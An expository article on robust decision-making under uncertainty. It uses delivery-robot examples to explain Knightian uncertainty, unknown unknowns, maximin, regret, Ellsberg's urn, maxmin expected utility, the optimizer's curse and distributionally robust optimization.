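# Worst cases that an agent cannot foresee: robust decisions under uncertainty from nature, adversaries and model error

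## What does it mean that an agent cannot foresee an outcome?

Decision-making under uncertainty is the study of how an agent should act when it does not know what its actions will lead to. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm, a program or a machine. The textbook method gives every possible outcome a probability and a value, and picks the action with the best average. This works well for dice and fire insurance. It works less well when nobody can justify the probabilities, when an opponent works against the agent, or when the list of outcomes is incomplete. Statisticians, economists, engineers and AI researchers have developed worst-case methods for these situations. An agent using these methods considers a set of possible descriptions of the world and picks the action whose worst result across them is best.

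Suppose a delivery robot has two routes from a restaurant to a customer (the numbers are invented). The street takes 12 minutes, plus 5 more if a crossing signal is red when the robot arrives. In logs from thousands of trips, the signal was red 40% of the time. The canal path takes 10 minutes, but a gate on it is sometimes shut, and then the robot has to turn back and the whole trip takes 20 minutes.

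The signal is a case of risk, which is uncertainty where the agent knows the probabilities or can estimate them. The street takes 12 + 0.4 × 5 = 14 minutes on average. The robot knows that the gate could be open or shut, but it has no timetable or record for it. If *p* is the chance that the gate is shut, the canal averages 10 + 10*p* minutes and beats the street whenever *p* is below 0.4. The robot's data don't show whether it is. This is Knightian uncertainty, where the agent can name the possibilities but can't justify assigning probabilities to them.

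Some events appear in neither calculation, such as a glass wall that the sensors do not register, or a baby goat. These are unknown unknowns. The robot assigns them no probability, not even a small or vague one, because its model does not include them. The goat is a real example from a talk by MJ Burk Chun, co-founder of the delivery company Serve Robotics, about what had confused the company's sidewalk robots, as reported in *Confused by baby goats, having car nightmares, struggling to move from LA* (Lichtenberg, 2025).

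### Risk, uncertainty and what the model leaves out

The distinction between risk and uncertainty goes back to the economist Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which uses "risk" for uncertainty that someone can measure and "uncertainty" for the rest. A group of similar cases makes measurement possible. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them does, so the loss becomes a fixed cost like labour or materials. Insurers do the same for fires by pooling many buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge the works cannot do this because, as Knight put it, the decision is so nearly unique that no one can tabulate enough others like it to get a meaningful frequency.

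Knight did not think the line between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty was sharp. No two buildings are quite alike and no business decision is wholly without precedent, so real cases fall between the extremes. He also conceded that people put odds on their unique decisions anyway, and that for someone facing a single case it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. This concession leads to the objection that the distinction has no practical use, because the robot must choose a route, and if it takes the canal it behaves exactly as if *p* were below 0.4.

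But behaving as if *p* were low is not evidence that it is. A company can plan a year of deliveries around a red-light frequency measured over thousands of trips, but it would be foolish to plan them around a gate frequency that an engineer made up. It is harder to say whether missing evidence should also change the rule of choice, as defenders of maximin hold. Under maximin, an agent picks the action whose worst result is best.

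In AI, the more familiar division is between known unknowns and unknown unknowns. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) defines known unknowns as the uncertain aspects of the world that a computer can reason about explicitly, and unknown unknowns as the aspects that its models do not capture. The robot's signal and its gate are both known unknowns, since the methods Dietterich lists for that category include intervals as well as probability distributions. Only the goat is an unknown unknown. Knight came close to this second category once, in an aside about events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement.

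Dietterich gives two reasons against trying to build a complete model. The first is that the list of relevant facts has no end. AI researchers call this the qualification problem when it concerns the preconditions of an action. For example, a car starts only if it has fuel, a charged battery and working parts, and if nobody has put a potato in the tail pipe. The ramification problem is the impossibility of listing every consequence of an action. The second reason is the amount of data required. Roughly speaking, the error of a learned model grows with its complexity and shrinks with the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an enormous amount of data to be accurate. This second argument weakens as data become easier to get, but the first does not, because there will always be relevant facts the designer has left out.

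### Unforeseen by whom?

Whether an outcome is unforeseen depends on whose model is in question. In Knight's example, two men face the same urn of red and black balls. One knows only that both colours are present, so he has to bet as if the chances were even. The other knows that there are three red balls for every black one, so he puts the chance of red at 75 percent. Likewise, the robot cannot predict the canal gate, but the man who locks it can.

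For a machine, the most important distinction is between what the agent can foresee and what its designer can. Dietterich's group trained a computer vision system to sort photographs of stream insects into 54 groups. The system had to put every image into one of these groups, so it classified a photograph of a leaf as an insect. Every entomologist on the project knew that nets pulled from a stream contain leaves and twigs, but the classifier had no category for them.

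Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, drew this as nested regions. The task is at the center. Around it is the modeled universe, which is everything the system can represent, then the known universe, which is everything the designer knows, and then the possible universe, which presumably has no boundary. The gaps between these regions need different remedies. If the designer knows about something that the system cannot represent, a longer checklist or a broader training set can fix the omission. A checklist cannot cover something outside the known universe, because nobody on the team could write the entry.

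On the same slides, Dietterich suggests that foundation models (very large models trained on broad collections of data) make the modeled universe nearly identical to the known one, though he warns that what they have learned may be unreliable. If he is right, that is a large gain, because many embarrassing failures are of the leaf-and-twig kind. But it would help only with outcomes that the machine's makers already know about, so outcomes that are possible but unknown would still be missing from the model.

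What counts as unknown also changes with experience. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, formalise this for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. They call the situations whose value the agent has estimated its "aware domain". An unknown unknown is a situation outside that domain, whose existence and value are both unknown to the agent. Once the agent encounters one, it joins the aware domain permanently. On this definition a baby goat can surprise a robot only once, which optimistically assumes that the robot recognises the goat as something new and classifies it correctly. *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Direction* (2025), a review, describes the understanding of how knowledge and uncertainty develop in open environments as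 still limited.

### Nature, adversaries and model error

The source of an agent's uncertainty matters as much as the extent of its knowledge, because the source determines what kind of evidence would help.

Nature here means weather, wear, traffic and everything else that affects the outcome without responding to the agent's plans. In January 2026 a Coco Robotics robot stalled on a railway track in Miami and was still there about 15 minutes later when a train came. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026), the company blamed a "rare hardware failure". The train timetable would have been the same had the robot taken another route. Records of breakdowns per thousand miles, trains per hour and the minutes needed to fetch a stranded robot help estimate such risks. Because nature does not react to the agent, past frequencies stay useful as long as conditions stay the same.

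*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) argues that conditions change, and that in an open world new events occur that have no statistical relation to earlier ones. The paper takes slow progress in robotics and self-driving cars as a sign of this, but that evidence is now dated. An analyst quoted in The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* put the number of delivery robots in the United States at roughly 5,000 in 2026, working mostly without incident. Past averages are evidently enough for a robot on most days, but the paper's argument still holds for days unlike any on record, when those averages don't help.

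An adversary is an opponent who chooses conditions to hurt the agent and can respond to its policy. The Business Times describes a crowd in Los Angeles that surrounded and pounded a delivery robot, a man in Miami who tried to throw one off a bridge, and three men in Sacramento who filmed themselves toppling one and drew nearly 2.5 million views. Not all of these people are adversaries in the strict sense. If a drunk kicks whatever robot rolls past, the company can plan for him as it does for bad weather, by counting how often such attacks happen. A thief who has learned that the robot takes the canal path at seven every evening is an adversary, because he will move to the street when the robot does.

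A low rate of past attacks gives only limited reassurance about future ones. Ali Kashani, the chief executive of the delivery-robot company Serve, told Semafor that people interfere in fewer than 1 percent of 100,000 trips. That figure applies to the attackers and robots of that period, and the rate can change. Coco says the alarm on its robots tends to deter tampering, while a video with millions of views may well encourage it. Evidence of what an attacker can do is more useful than a frequency. It includes how close he can get, what he can see of the robot's plans, and what a hired tester manages to break in an afternoon. Even then, the designer protects only against attacks that somebody thought of. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, acknowledges that modelling attacks relies on known unknowns.

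Model error, the gap between the agent's model of the world and the world, comes in at least three forms. The mildest is estimation error, where the model has the right structure but the wrong numbers, and more data of the same kind will correct it. Suppose someone checks the canal gate on ten days and finds it shut on two. The estimate is 0.2, but a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.56, which includes the break-even value of 0.4. If they instead check on a hundred days and find it shut on twenty, the interval narrows to about 0.13 to 0.29, which is below 0.4, so the canal is the better choice.

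Further checks do not correct a model whose structure is wrong. Suppose the gate is shut every Sunday and open the rest of the week. More checks give a more precise estimate of how often it is shut, one day in seven, but a robot that relies on that frequency still takes the canal every day and arrives six minutes later than necessary each Sunday. Sorting the same records by weekday would help, because it would show the pattern in the model's errors.

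The worst way to fail to foresee an outcome is to lack a variable that it depends on. In March 2026 a Serve robot drove into the glass wall of a Chicago bus shelter and shattered it. The company said that all three of the robot's sensor systems had failed to detect the wall (AI Incident Database). Two days later a Coco robot broke a panel at another shelter in the city. Coco told reporters that it was the first such collision in more than 1 million miles (Fox Business, *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*). Presumably everyone at both companies knew that bus shelters have glass walls, but the Serve robot had no reading that distinguished the wall from open air. Another million miles with the same sensors might only have led to more collisions.

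An unknown unknown is model error caused by a missing variable, seen from the agent's side. Correcting it calls for a new kind of measurement. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* describes one candidate, sensing with sound, which does not pass through glass as light does. Serve's immediate remedy was a cruder rule that makes its robots slow down near bus shelters. Because the rule depends on the robot's location, it would not help at a glass shopfront, where the company has to rely on the changes to perception hardware and software that it also announced.

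### The basic tools

Most of the methods for coping with all this share a small vocabulary. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of step-by-step choice. It has states (the robot is at the restaurant, the robot is at a shut gate), actions (go on, turn back), a reward *R* for each action in each state, and transition probabilities *P*, which give the chance of each next state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action and not on how the agent got there. A policy, written π, is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off: with γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for 0.9³, or about 0.73 of its face value. The value of a policy is the average discounted sum of its rewards:

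$$V^{\pi}_{P}=\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,\pi(s_t))\right]$$

Suppose the robot receives a reward of −1 for each minute of the trip. The trip is short enough that we can set γ to 1, and the policy "take the street" then has a value of −14.

The nominal model, P̂, is the agent's best single estimate of how the world behaves. After ten checks of the gate it contains the number 0.2, and under it the canal takes 12 minutes on average. An uncertainty set is the collection of models against which the agent wants protection, usually all those within some distance *r* of the nominal one, where *r* is the radius:

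$$U_r=\{P: d(P,\hat P)\le r\}$$

Only the gate is uncertain, so the distance is the difference between *p* and 0.2. The worst model in the set has *p* = 0.2 + *r*, which gives the canal an average of 12 + 10*r* minutes. At a radius of 0.1, that average is 13 minutes and a cautious robot still takes the canal. At 0.3, it is 15 minutes and the robot takes the street. The choice changes at a radius of 0.2, so the designer effectively chooses the route by setting the radius.

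Regret measures the shortfall from the best choice that the agent could have made had it known the truth:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,P)=\max_{\pi'}V^{\pi'}_{P}-V^{\pi}_{P}$$

Taking the street has a regret of 4 minutes if the gate turns out to be open, and taking the canal has a regret of 6 minutes if it is shut.

Now let the radius grow to 0.8, so that the set contains every value that *p* can take, from 0 to 1. The robot chooses the street, with a guaranteed average of 14 minutes whatever the gate does. But suppose that the glass bus shelter stands on the street. Every model in the set treats that stretch of pavement as clear, and enlarging the range of *p* cannot add a wall to any of them, so the robot's caution about the gate leads it into the glass. Dietterich describes engineered systems in general as "robust yet fragile" because they withstand anticipated hazards but are vulnerable to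 new ones.

A worst-case guarantee means that if the true model lies in the set, the result will be no worse than the stated bound. This assumption about the true model is called realizability in learning theory. When it fails, the bound may still hold by luck, but the proof does not support it. How much does protection inside the set help an agent whose worst case lies outside it?

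## How should one choose when the probabilities are unknown?

An agent that can list the possibilities but can't put odds on them still has to choose, and the rules that people have proposed for this disagree even on very small problems. Suppose the delivery robot has to cross a river on a winter morning. The bridge is fast if it is dry and very bad if it is icy. The road around is slow in both cases but a little safer on ice. The robot has no thermometer and no records for this bridge. In invented units, where more is better, the payoffs are:

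| | Dry | Icy |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10 | 0 |
| Road | 4 | 1 |

Under maximin, the robot looks at the worst payoff on each route, which is 0 for the bridge and 1 for the road, and takes the road. The rule comes from the theory of two-player games in which one player gains whatever the other loses. The statistician Abraham Wald extended it to problems without an opponent. If *u*(*a*, *s*) is the payoff of action *a* in state *s*, Wald's rule is

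$$\max_a\,\min_s\,u(a,s)$$

Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed minimax regret in 1951. An action's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best action under the same conditions, and the agent picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. On a dry morning the bridge is the best route, so the road has a regret of 10 − 4 = 6. On an icy morning the road is best, and the bridge has a regret of 1. The robot therefore takes the bridge, because the bridge's largest regret is 1, compared with 6 for the road.

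The robot could also act as if it knew the odds. Under the principle of indifference, usually credited to Laplace, an agent assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when it has no reason to think one more likely than another. With ice and dry equally likely, the bridge averages 5 and the road 2.5, so the robot takes the bridge. But the answer depends on how the designer divides up the possibilities. If *q* is the chance of ice, the bridge averages 10(1 − *q*) and the road 4 − 3*q*, so the road is better when *q* exceeds 6/7, or about 0.86. A designer who lists "dry" alongside seven kinds of ice gets a *q* of 7/8, or 0.875, from the same principle, and that robot takes the road.

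### An option that nobody takes

Now suppose a tunnel opens. On icy mornings the city reserves it for deliveries, so taking it yields 8. On dry mornings it is jammed with cars, so taking it yields 0.

| | Dry | Icy | Regret if dry | Regret if icy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Road | 4 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Tunnel | 0 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A robot that minimizes its largest regret now takes the road instead of the bridge. Although the robot does not use the tunnel, the tunnel raises the best result available on icy mornings from 1 to 8. This increases the bridge's largest regret from 1 to 8, but the road's only from 6 to 7.

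This looks worse when the options are compared in pairs. If the robot can choose only between the road and the tunnel, its largest regret is 7 on the road and 4 in the tunnel, so it takes the tunnel. The road therefore loses to both the bridge and the tunnel in pairwise choices but wins when all three are available.

Regret's dependence on unused options seems clearly a fault if the payoffs already include everything that matters. The customer gets the same delivery at the same time whether or not the tunnel exists. The dependence also lets anyone who can add options to the menu steer the agent without offering it anything it would take. One defence is that regret compares an outcome with what was available, and the tunnel changes what was available. If a dispatcher reviews every trip against the best route of that day, a robot judged by those reviews has reason to take the tunnel into account.

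Maximin has no such dependence, since the road's worst payoff is 1 whatever other options are available. But its choice of the road when the tunnel is open is also odd. The bridge has a better average than the road whenever *q* is below 6/7, and the tunnel does whenever *q* is above 4/11, so the road does not have the best average at any chance of ice.

### A range of probabilities

The robot's ignorance is seldom total. Perhaps the town is mild enough that nobody would defend a chance of ice below 0.1 or above 0.6, although nobody could defend any particular number in between either. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave a theory of choice for an agent in this position. A prior is the probability distribution that an agent starts with. Their agent has a whole set *C* of priors, works out the average payoff of each action under every one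 of them, and judges the action by the lowest average:

$$\max_a\,\min_{P\in C}\,\mathbb{E}_P[u(a)]$$

If the chance of ice is between 0.1 and 0.6, the lowest average is 10 × 0.4 = 4 for the bridge and 4 − 3 × 0.6 = 2.2 for the road, so the robot takes the bridge. If the range is 0.1 to 0.9, the lowest averages are 1.0 for the bridge and 1.3 for the road, so it takes the road. A higher chance of ice lowers the average on both routes, so only the upper end of the range matters, and the robot switches to the road when that end exceeds 6/7.

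Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility. Its two extremes are Wald's maximin and the ordinary expected-value rule. If the range of probabilities runs from 0 to 1, each option's lowest average payoff is its worst payoff, so the rule becomes Wald's maximin. The agent simply maximizes its average payoff if the range is a single number. How wide to make the range is a separate problem, discussed later.

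### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known evidence that people use something other than a single prior comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black and yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asked people to choose between two bets, and then between two more:

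| | Red (30) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet on black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people preferred red to black in the first pair, and black or yellow to red or yellow in the second. No single prior can produce both choices. If the agent's probabilities for the three colours are *r*, *b* and *y*, the first preference means *r* > *b*. The second means *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, which simplifies to *b* > *r*. The size of the prize makes no difference, as long as the agent prefers it to nothing.

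Wald's maximin does not explain the choices either. The worst payoff of every bet is $0, so a maximin agent would be indifferent throughout, as would an agent that minimizes its largest regret. The choices can be explained if a person has a set of priors and judges each bet by its lowest expected payoff across the set. Suppose the chance of red is 1/3 under every prior, and the chance of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The bet on red is then worth $33.33 under every prior, while the bet on black is worth $0 if there are no black balls. The bet on black or yellow is worth $66.67 under every prior, while the bet on red or yellow is worth only $33.33 if there are no yellow balls. The person therefore makes both of the usual choices. A narrower set gives the same result as long as it allows both fewer and more than 30 black balls.

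Ellsberg also used two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Knight's man bets on the unknown urn as if the chances were even, but Ellsberg found that most people preferred the known urn whether they were betting on red or on black. Many still preferred it when only 49 of its 100 balls were the winning colour, so they were willing to accept a slightly lower chance of winning in order to know what that chance was.

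Ellsberg gathered his evidence about behaviour informally, by putting hypothetical questions to colleagues and giving them time to reconsider. Laboratory studies from the mid-1960s onwards found the same pattern, and Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, describe it as ubiquitous in the real world. Ellsberg's method also tested whether careful people would take back their choices after seeing that they violated Savage's axioms. Some did, but several wanted to keep them, including Savage himself. Others, among them the economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu, had never made the usual choices.

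Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out which assumptions such people do satisfy. They kept most of the standard ones: the agent can rank all its options consistently, its preferences have no sudden jumps, and it never prefers an option that is worse in every state. They replaced the independence axiom with two weaker conditions.

They call one of these uncertainty aversion: if an agent is indifferent between two options, it likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. Ellsberg's urn shows why someone would want this. The bet on black and the bet on yellow are each worth $0 in the worst case. But if a fair coin decides which of the two bets a person gets, the chance of winning is half the share of black plus half the share of yellow, which is known to be exactly 1/3 whatever the urn contains.

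The other condition, certainty-independence, is that mixing two options with the same sure payoff does not change their order. A sure payoff can't offset the uncertainty in either option, so it gives the agent no reason to reverse its preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent satisfies all these conditions exactly when it behaves as if it had a set of priors and judged each action by its lowest average utility across them. The set, which they take to be closed and convex, is unique unless the agent is indifferent between everything, so an observer could in principle recover it from the agent's choices. Their theorem does not determine which priors a designer should include in the set.

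### The case for a single prior

Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) contains the strongest argument against these methods. Savage listed conditions that he thought a reasonable person would want to meet, and proved that anyone who meets them acts as if maximizing expected utility under one prior. One condition is that the agent has a single consistent ranking of its options. Agents that minimize regret don't meet this condition, as Ellsberg noted and as the example of the robot with the tunnel shows.

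The sure-thing principle says that if two options pay the same amount in some state, that amount should not affect the choice between them. In the urn, the two pairs of bets differ only in what both bets pay if the ball is yellow, which is $0 in the first pair and $100 in the second. Switching between the pairs therefore violates the principle. People who switch answer that the yellow payoff affects how much they know about their chances. Anywhere from none to two thirds of the balls could be black, but exactly two thirds are either black or yellow.

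Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, illustrated the problem with the toss of a fair coin. In package A, heads gives the bet on red and tails gives the bet on black or yellow. In package B, heads gives the bet on black and tails gives the bet on red or yellow. A person who makes the usual choices prefers package A's bet whichever way the coin lands. Yet the packages are equally good, because in both of them each colour wins on exactly one side of the coin, so the chance of winning is one half whichever colour is drawn.

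An agent with a set of priors can accept this. Before the toss, it values both packages at $50 and will not pay to exchange one for the other. But after the toss, an agent holding package B would pay to exchange whichever bet it got. If it pays $5, it ends up with the same half chance of $100 it started with, but is $5 poorer. The agent can avoid this loss if it can commit to a plan before the toss, but not if it decides afresh at each step. This is a real drawback of using a set of priors, and the same difficulty arises when an agent has to update the set as it learns.

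The philosopher John Rawls argued that people choosing the basic rules of a society, without knowing their own place in it, would choose by maximin. The economist John Harsanyi (1975) objected in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, using the example of a person in New York who is offered two jobs. One is in New York and is dull and badly paid. The other is excellent, but taking it means flying to Chicago the next day. Because the plane might crash, and dying is worse than having a dull job, a maximin agent stays in New York however safe the plane is and however good the Chicago job is. By the same reasoning, the agent could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

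Harsanyi's basic objection to maximin is that it makes behaviour depend wholly on a single event, however unlikely. Maximin also gives great influence to whoever lists the possible events. Suppose the robot's designer adds a column to the bridge table in which a landslide buries the road. The road's payoff in that column is −50, and the bridge's is 0 there too. A maximin robot then switches to the bridge, even if no landslide has hit the road in ten thousand years. Omitting a hazard from the table can also decide the choice.

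### What can be said for caution

Harsanyi's examples are much less damaging to maxmin expected utility than to plain maximin. Suppose death has a value of 0, the New York job 90 and the Chicago job 100 (again, invented numbers), and the traveller is sure from airlines' long records that the chance of a crash is at most 1 in 100,000. The lowest expected value for Chicago is then 99.999, which is above 90, so the cautious traveller gets on the plane. Plain maximin gives an absurd answer because it ignores evidence about probabilities, which a set of priors can include. Maxmin expected utility gives the same answer only if the set is so wide that a crash could be likely, and that fear might be reasonable for an experimental aircraft with no flight record.

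Rawls's more basic reply was that nobody should rely on probabilities that no evidence supports. Harsanyi answered that an agent can't avoid them. If someone can choose between getting $100 if a candidate wins an election and getting $100 if the candidate loses, taking the first bet implicitly puts the chance of winning at one half or more. This inference works for a single choice but can fail for several choices together. In Ellsberg's urn example, the two choices imply contradictory probabilities for black.

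Even where the inference works, it doesn't help the designer find the number, as with the canal gate. Ellsberg suggested that a person's best guess might change almost hourly with mood, while the worst average that still seems reasonable could look much more solid. A designer may likewise be able to defend a range but not any particular point in it.

The two sides are also closer than they look, because a maximin choice is often the best choice under some particular prior. This is the least favorable prior, the one under which even the best available action does as badly as possible. If the chance of ice is between 0.1 and 0.9, the least favorable prior puts it at 0.9. An ordinary expected-value agent that believed in a 90% chance of ice would compare 1.0 for the bridge with 1.3 for the road and take the road, as the cautious robot does. If the range extends to 1, the least favorable prior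 makes ice certain. Harsanyi criticized maximin for this reason, since following it amounts to giving the worst possibility a probability of one or nearly one.

With the tunnel open, the match fails for a robot that must pick one route, because the road is not best at any chance of ice. The match returns if the robot may choose at random. If it takes the bridge with probability 4/9 and the tunnel with probability 5/9, its average payoff is 10 × 4/9 = 4.44 on a dry morning and 8 × 5/9 = 4.44 on an icy one, which beats the road in both cases. The least favorable prior now puts the chance of ice at 5/9, where the bridge and the tunnel both average 4.44 and the road only 2.33. Game theory's minimax theorem guarantees such a match quite generally when the agent can randomize. The theorem assumes that the ice doesn't depend on how the random choice came out, which is safe to assume about weather.

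It is strange, however, to call a least favorable prior a belief, because it can change when only the available options change. When the robot considered every chance of ice from 0 to 1, opening the tunnel moved the least favorable chance from 1 to 5/9, even though the tunnel does not affect the weather. Ellsberg called the cautious person conservative rather than pessimistic, meaning that such a person acts as if the worst were more likely without expecting it to happen.

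### Between the best estimate and the worst case

Judging an action only by its worst average wastes information if the agent also has a best estimate. Ellsberg proposed a rule that uses both. Let ρ, between 0 and 1, be the agent's confidence in its estimate. The agent scores each action by

$$\rho\cdot(\text{average under the best estimate})+(1-\rho)\cdot(\text{worst average in the set})$$

Suppose the robot's best estimate of the chance of ice is 0.5 and its range is 0.1 to 0.9. At ρ = 1/4, the bridge scores 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 2.0, and the road scores 0.25 × 2.5 + 0.75 × 1.3 = 1.6. Even with this modest confidence, the robot chooses the bridge. It prefers the road only when ρ is below about 0.11.

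Ellsberg warned that a rule of this kind tends to favour familiar options over new ones, because the probabilities of familiar options seem better known. He added that this confidence may be mistaken, "based on ignoring some treacherous possibilities". For example, if nobody has listed everything that could happen on a route, its range of probabilities can be too narrow and make the route look safe.

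The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a different compromise, known as multiplier preferences. Their agent starts from a nominal model P̂ and considers every other model, but charges each one a penalty that grows with its distance from P̂:

$$V(a)=\min_{P}\left\{\mathbb{E}_P[u(a)]+\theta\,D(P\,\|\,\hat P)\right\}=-\theta\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\left[e^{-u(a)/\theta}\right]$$

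Here *D* is relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For the bridge, with a nominal chance of ice q̂, it is *q* log(*q*/q̂) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − q̂)). The number θ is the price of departing from the nominal model, so a high θ means that the agent trusts the model. If q̂ is 0.5, the two routes have these values:

| θ | Bridge | Road | Choice |
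|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (full trust) | 5.00 | 2.50 | Bridge |
| 10 | 3.80 | 2.39 | Bridge |
| 5 | 2.83 | 2.28 | Bridge |
| 2 | 1.37 | 1.98 | Road |
| Near 0 (no trust) | 0.00 | 1.00 | Road |

The choice changes when θ is about 3.4. At θ = 5, the model that determines the bridge's value has a 0.88 chance of ice, and the one for the road has a 0.65 chance. Ice is worse for the robot on the bridge, so the bridge's model can depart further from the nominal model before the penalty outweighs the extra loss. The penalty also avoids the sharp cutoff of a fixed range, which counts a chance of 0.90 in full and ignores a chance of 0.91.

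The right-hand side of the formula contains only the nominal model, so an agent that trusted P̂ completely but disliked low payoffs more strongly would rank the routes in the same way. Multiplier preferences therefore satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle, but by themselves they do not produce the usual choices in the urn. If the nominal model gives each colour a probability of one third, red and black get the same score. To make the agent prefer red, the designer has to treat the known share of red balls as certain and apply the penalty only to the split between black and yellow.

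If the nominal model P̂ gives an event a probability of exactly zero, every model that gives it a positive probability has infinite relative entropy with respect to P̂, so its penalty is infinite for any positive θ. A robot whose nominal model gives a bridge collapse zero probability will therefore never take a collapse into account, however little it trusts that model.

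## How can a decision be protected against a wrong probability distribution?

The robot at the icy bridge was given a range of probabilities. Usually, a designer instead has some data, fits a nominal model to them and picks the decision that looks best under that model. That decision tends to turn out worse than expected, even when the estimates are right on average.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a delivery company tests three new routes that would all save the same time per trip. Each test has a random error with a standard deviation of one minute, equally likely to raise or lower the estimated saving. The company picks the route with the highest estimate, which the error has probably raised. By the calculations in *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), the estimate for the chosen route is 0.85 minutes too high on average. The average excess is 1.03 minutes with four routes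 and 1.54 minutes with ten.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that holds for any shape of error distribution. It compares the chosen route with the truly best one. The chosen route's estimate is at least as high, since that is why the company chose it, and its true value is no higher. The excess of its estimate over its true value is therefore at least as large as the best route's excess. The best route's excess averages zero, because which route is best does not depend on the estimates, so the chosen route's excess averages zero or more.

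The average excess is largest when the routes' true savings are equal, and it falls to 0.54 minutes when they are one minute apart. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) fixed in a published correction. Errors that all the options share also do less harm because they raise or lower every estimate together, as a wrong figure for the city's traffic would.

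When every estimate is equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate may still be the best bet, even though that estimate is too high. When some options are less well tested than others, relying on the highest estimate can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose new routes save no time on average, with a standard deviation of one minute across routes. A well-tested route shows a saving of 1.0 minutes with a standard error of 0.5, and a barely tested one shows 1.3 with a standard error of 1. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which pulls noisier estimates more strongly towards the average. If the true savings and the errors are normally distributed, the combined estimates are 0.8 minutes for the well-tested route and 0.65 for the other, so the well-tested route is the better choice.

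Ben-Haim objects that this remedy requires someone to supply the prior. A cautious rule can produce the same reversal without one. If the company values each route at one standard error below its estimate, it compares 0.5 with 0.3 and again takes the well-tested route.

Checking a decision against the model that produced it does not reveal errors in that model. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found 55 papers from a decade of the journal *Management Science* that report gains from a data-driven policy. All but two computed the gain with a model that predicts what would have happened under choices nobody made. They then simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one, and this method still reported employment gains of around 60 percent.

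A common safeguard is to split the data, so that one model picks the policy and another evaluates it. Bastani and colleagues show that this can fail because both models may share a bias. Flexible models, for instance, shrink their estimates toward zero where data are sparse, and an optimizer can exploit this bias in both halves of the data. Bastani and colleagues' simulation doesn't prove that the published gains for refugees, which range from 22 to 75 percent, are false. One of the teams that published those gains has since produced estimates without the predictive model.

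The same bias appears when an agent minimizes its average loss over a sample, a method called sample average approximation. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces it to Jensen's inequality, which here implies that the lowest average loss found in a sample is, on average across samples, no higher than the lowest true expected loss. More data make the error smaller, but according to *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023), the chance that the estimate is too optimistic does not vanish as the sample grows. *From Data to Decisions* (2017) calls the probability that the true expected loss exceeds the predicted loss "out-of-sample disappointment" and requires a method to keep it low.

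### From the worst outcome to the worst distribution

One response is to drop probabilities. Robust optimization, which Soyster introduced in 1973, applies Wald's maximin rule by choosing the decision with the smallest worst-case loss over a set of outcomes that the designer specifies. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) notes that robust optimization treats every outcome in the set alike, so it can be too conservative for practical use.

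Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) keeps the probabilities but does not trust them. If *x* is the decision, *Z* the uncertain quantity, ℓ(*x*, *Z*) the loss and *U* the uncertainty set, now a set of probability distributions, the objective is

$$\min_x\,\max_{P\in U}\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,Z)]$$

This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule written for losses. Robust optimization is the extreme case in which *U* contains every distribution over the set of outcomes.

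The field usually dates itself from an inventory problem that Herbert Scarf solved in 1958. A seller has to order stock before knowing the demand, and knows only its mean and variance. Suppose a kitchen cooks meals each morning for 2 apiece, sells them for 10 and throws away the rest (invented numbers). Demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20. With mean μ, standard deviation σ, price *p* and cost *c*, Scarf's order is

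$$q^*=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{p-c}{c}}-\sqrt{\frac{c}{p-c}}\right)$$

which comes to 115 meals. The worst distribution for that order has a demand of 90 on four days out of five and 140 on the fifth. It has the right mean and standard deviation, and it leaves the kitchen an average profit of 720. No distribution with that mean and standard deviation can push the profit lower.

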